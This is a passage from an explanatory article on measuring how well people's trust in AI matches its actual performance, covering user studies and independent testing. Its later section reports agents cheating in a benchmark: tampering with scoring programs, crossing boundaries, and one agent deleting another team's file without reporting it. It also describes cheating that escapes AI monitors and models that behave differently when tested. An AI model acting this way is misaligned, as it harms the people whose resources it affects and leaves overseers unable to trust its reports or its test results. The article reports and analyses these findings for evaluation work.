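She undertrusts the unit by 10 points on easy pairs and overtrusts it by 25 on hard ones, which averages out to mild overtrust of 7.5 points. A manager who saw only the average might tell her to be slightly more sceptical of everything. She would then waste more time on easy pairs and still be far too ready to accept the unit's verdict on siblings.

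A colleague who expected 77.5% for both kinds would have an average error of zero, even though he would be wrong by 17.5 points every time. Averaging the errors without their signs would reveal this, giving 17.5 points for each officer, but it would not show which cases either of them misjudges.

The average also depends on how common the hard cases are. If only one pair in 20 is hard, the unit is right about 93.25% of the time overall, and the first officer's estimate of 85% is 8.25 points too low. The same belief about the same unit now counts as undertrust instead of overtrust, although she would still accept impostors who looked like the passport holder.

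### Trust compared with performance in 2026

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared both kinds of measure with an AI's actual results. In the study, 418 UK adults saw predictions from an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust and accuracy, and filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end. The 10% of participants who judged the AI's accuracy best earned a bonus.

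The set of cases that people saw accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in their questionnaire scores, compared with 6.4% in their case-by-case trust ratings and 6.8% in their estimates of accuracy. A manager would have learned slightly more about whether users had noticed a difference in quality by asking about particular predictions than by using the questionnaire.

The researchers did not tell participants which predictions were right, which left them much like the doctor who never learns the correct diagnosis. Participants had to judge from the photograph, the AI's scores and a map of the areas that had influenced it, with only a short lesson on what melanoma looks like. The lack of feedback may also be why the study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. That result is weak, though, because the researchers could not get a reliable statistical model of how calibration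 changed.

People's average case-by-case trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions they had seen, whichever of five introductions to the AI they had received. The researchers suspect that this match was a coincidence, and an average can match even when the individual judgements are badly off, as with the officer who expected 77.5% for everything.

They also analysed the gap between people's ratings and the AI's performance. For case-by-case trust, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, which they took as a sign that people had noticed how good the predictions were. But part of that figure comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction 70, and the AI was right 60% of the time in one set and 80% in another, the gaps would be +10 and −10. The set would then account for all the variation, even though nobody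 had noticed any difference. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is a better guide to what people noticed.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure calibration while people were using a chatbot. Their program estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each as a number from 0 to 1, and subtracts trustworthiness from trust. If the gap is too large in either direction, the program displays a warning and gives the chatbot an extra instruction. They ran 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, with 144 recorded steps.

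The trust estimate was based about 85% on whether people accepted the chatbot's output and about 15% on their ratings, so it mostly measured reliance. The trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark and then changed with an observer's judgement of what was happening, not with the number of correct answers.

Subtracting single numbers also discards information about the evidence behind them. The program calculates trustworthiness as the midpoint between the strength of the evidence that the chatbot is trustworthy and 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it is not. If there is no evidence about a chatbot, these figures are 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. If there is plenty of evidence about another chatbot and it divides equally, both figures are 0.5, so it scores 0.5 too. The first chatbot needs testing, while the second probably does some tasks well and others badly, and its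 users need to know which. Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration should be based on the evidence itself and not on the difference between two numbers.

### Evidence that does not come from users

Measuring calibration and appropriate reliance requires a record of how often the system was right. Users usually can't supply one, so it has to come from people who test, audit or certify the system.

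In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat on ordinary work. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

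Users would have trouble finding this out for themselves. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The person who had given it the job would have found plenty of free space and might well have rated "The system is dependable" a 7.

The gap between the best and worst agents is far too large to be chance, but the order of the leaders is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% as a plausible range for its true rate. A low cheating rate also doesn't show that an agent is sound in other ways. Google's newest models cheated more often than the leaders, but they were among the strongest in tests of whether instructions hidden in a document or web page could hijack an agent.

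Testers can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for it and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Undetected cheating can make an agent look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems by finding information they would not have had in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in developers' training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions. The company pays for its public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though it has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

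*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes more general limits of tests before release. Capable models can increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A test also records one moment, while the system and the ways people use it keep changing. Finally, tests usually cover only the model, not the organization that runs it, the people who use it or the effects on everyone else. For example, an audit revealed the vendor's access to passengers' images, but the government's test of airport identity checks did not.

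Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems based on their results in use, including evidence of benefit. Their argument is partly economic. If buyers can't tell a sound system from an unsound one with the same marketing, they won't pay extra for it, and its maker has little reason to spend money on safety. Publishing the system's faults may not help, because critics and competitors can use them against the maker while less honest rivals disclose nothing. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with better practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

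Certification would let buyers rely on someone else's assessment, as car buyers do with safety tests. The proposal does not show that certified AI systems would work better, though, and a certificate's value would depend on what the certifiers examined. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 conference papers, found that researchers mostly define trustworthiness by technical properties such as robustness and transparency and pay less attention to the setting in which people use a system. It also warns that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it. If a vendor persuaded certifiers to define an airport unit's trustworthiness as matching accuracy alone, the unit could be certified while the vendor kept copying passengers' images.
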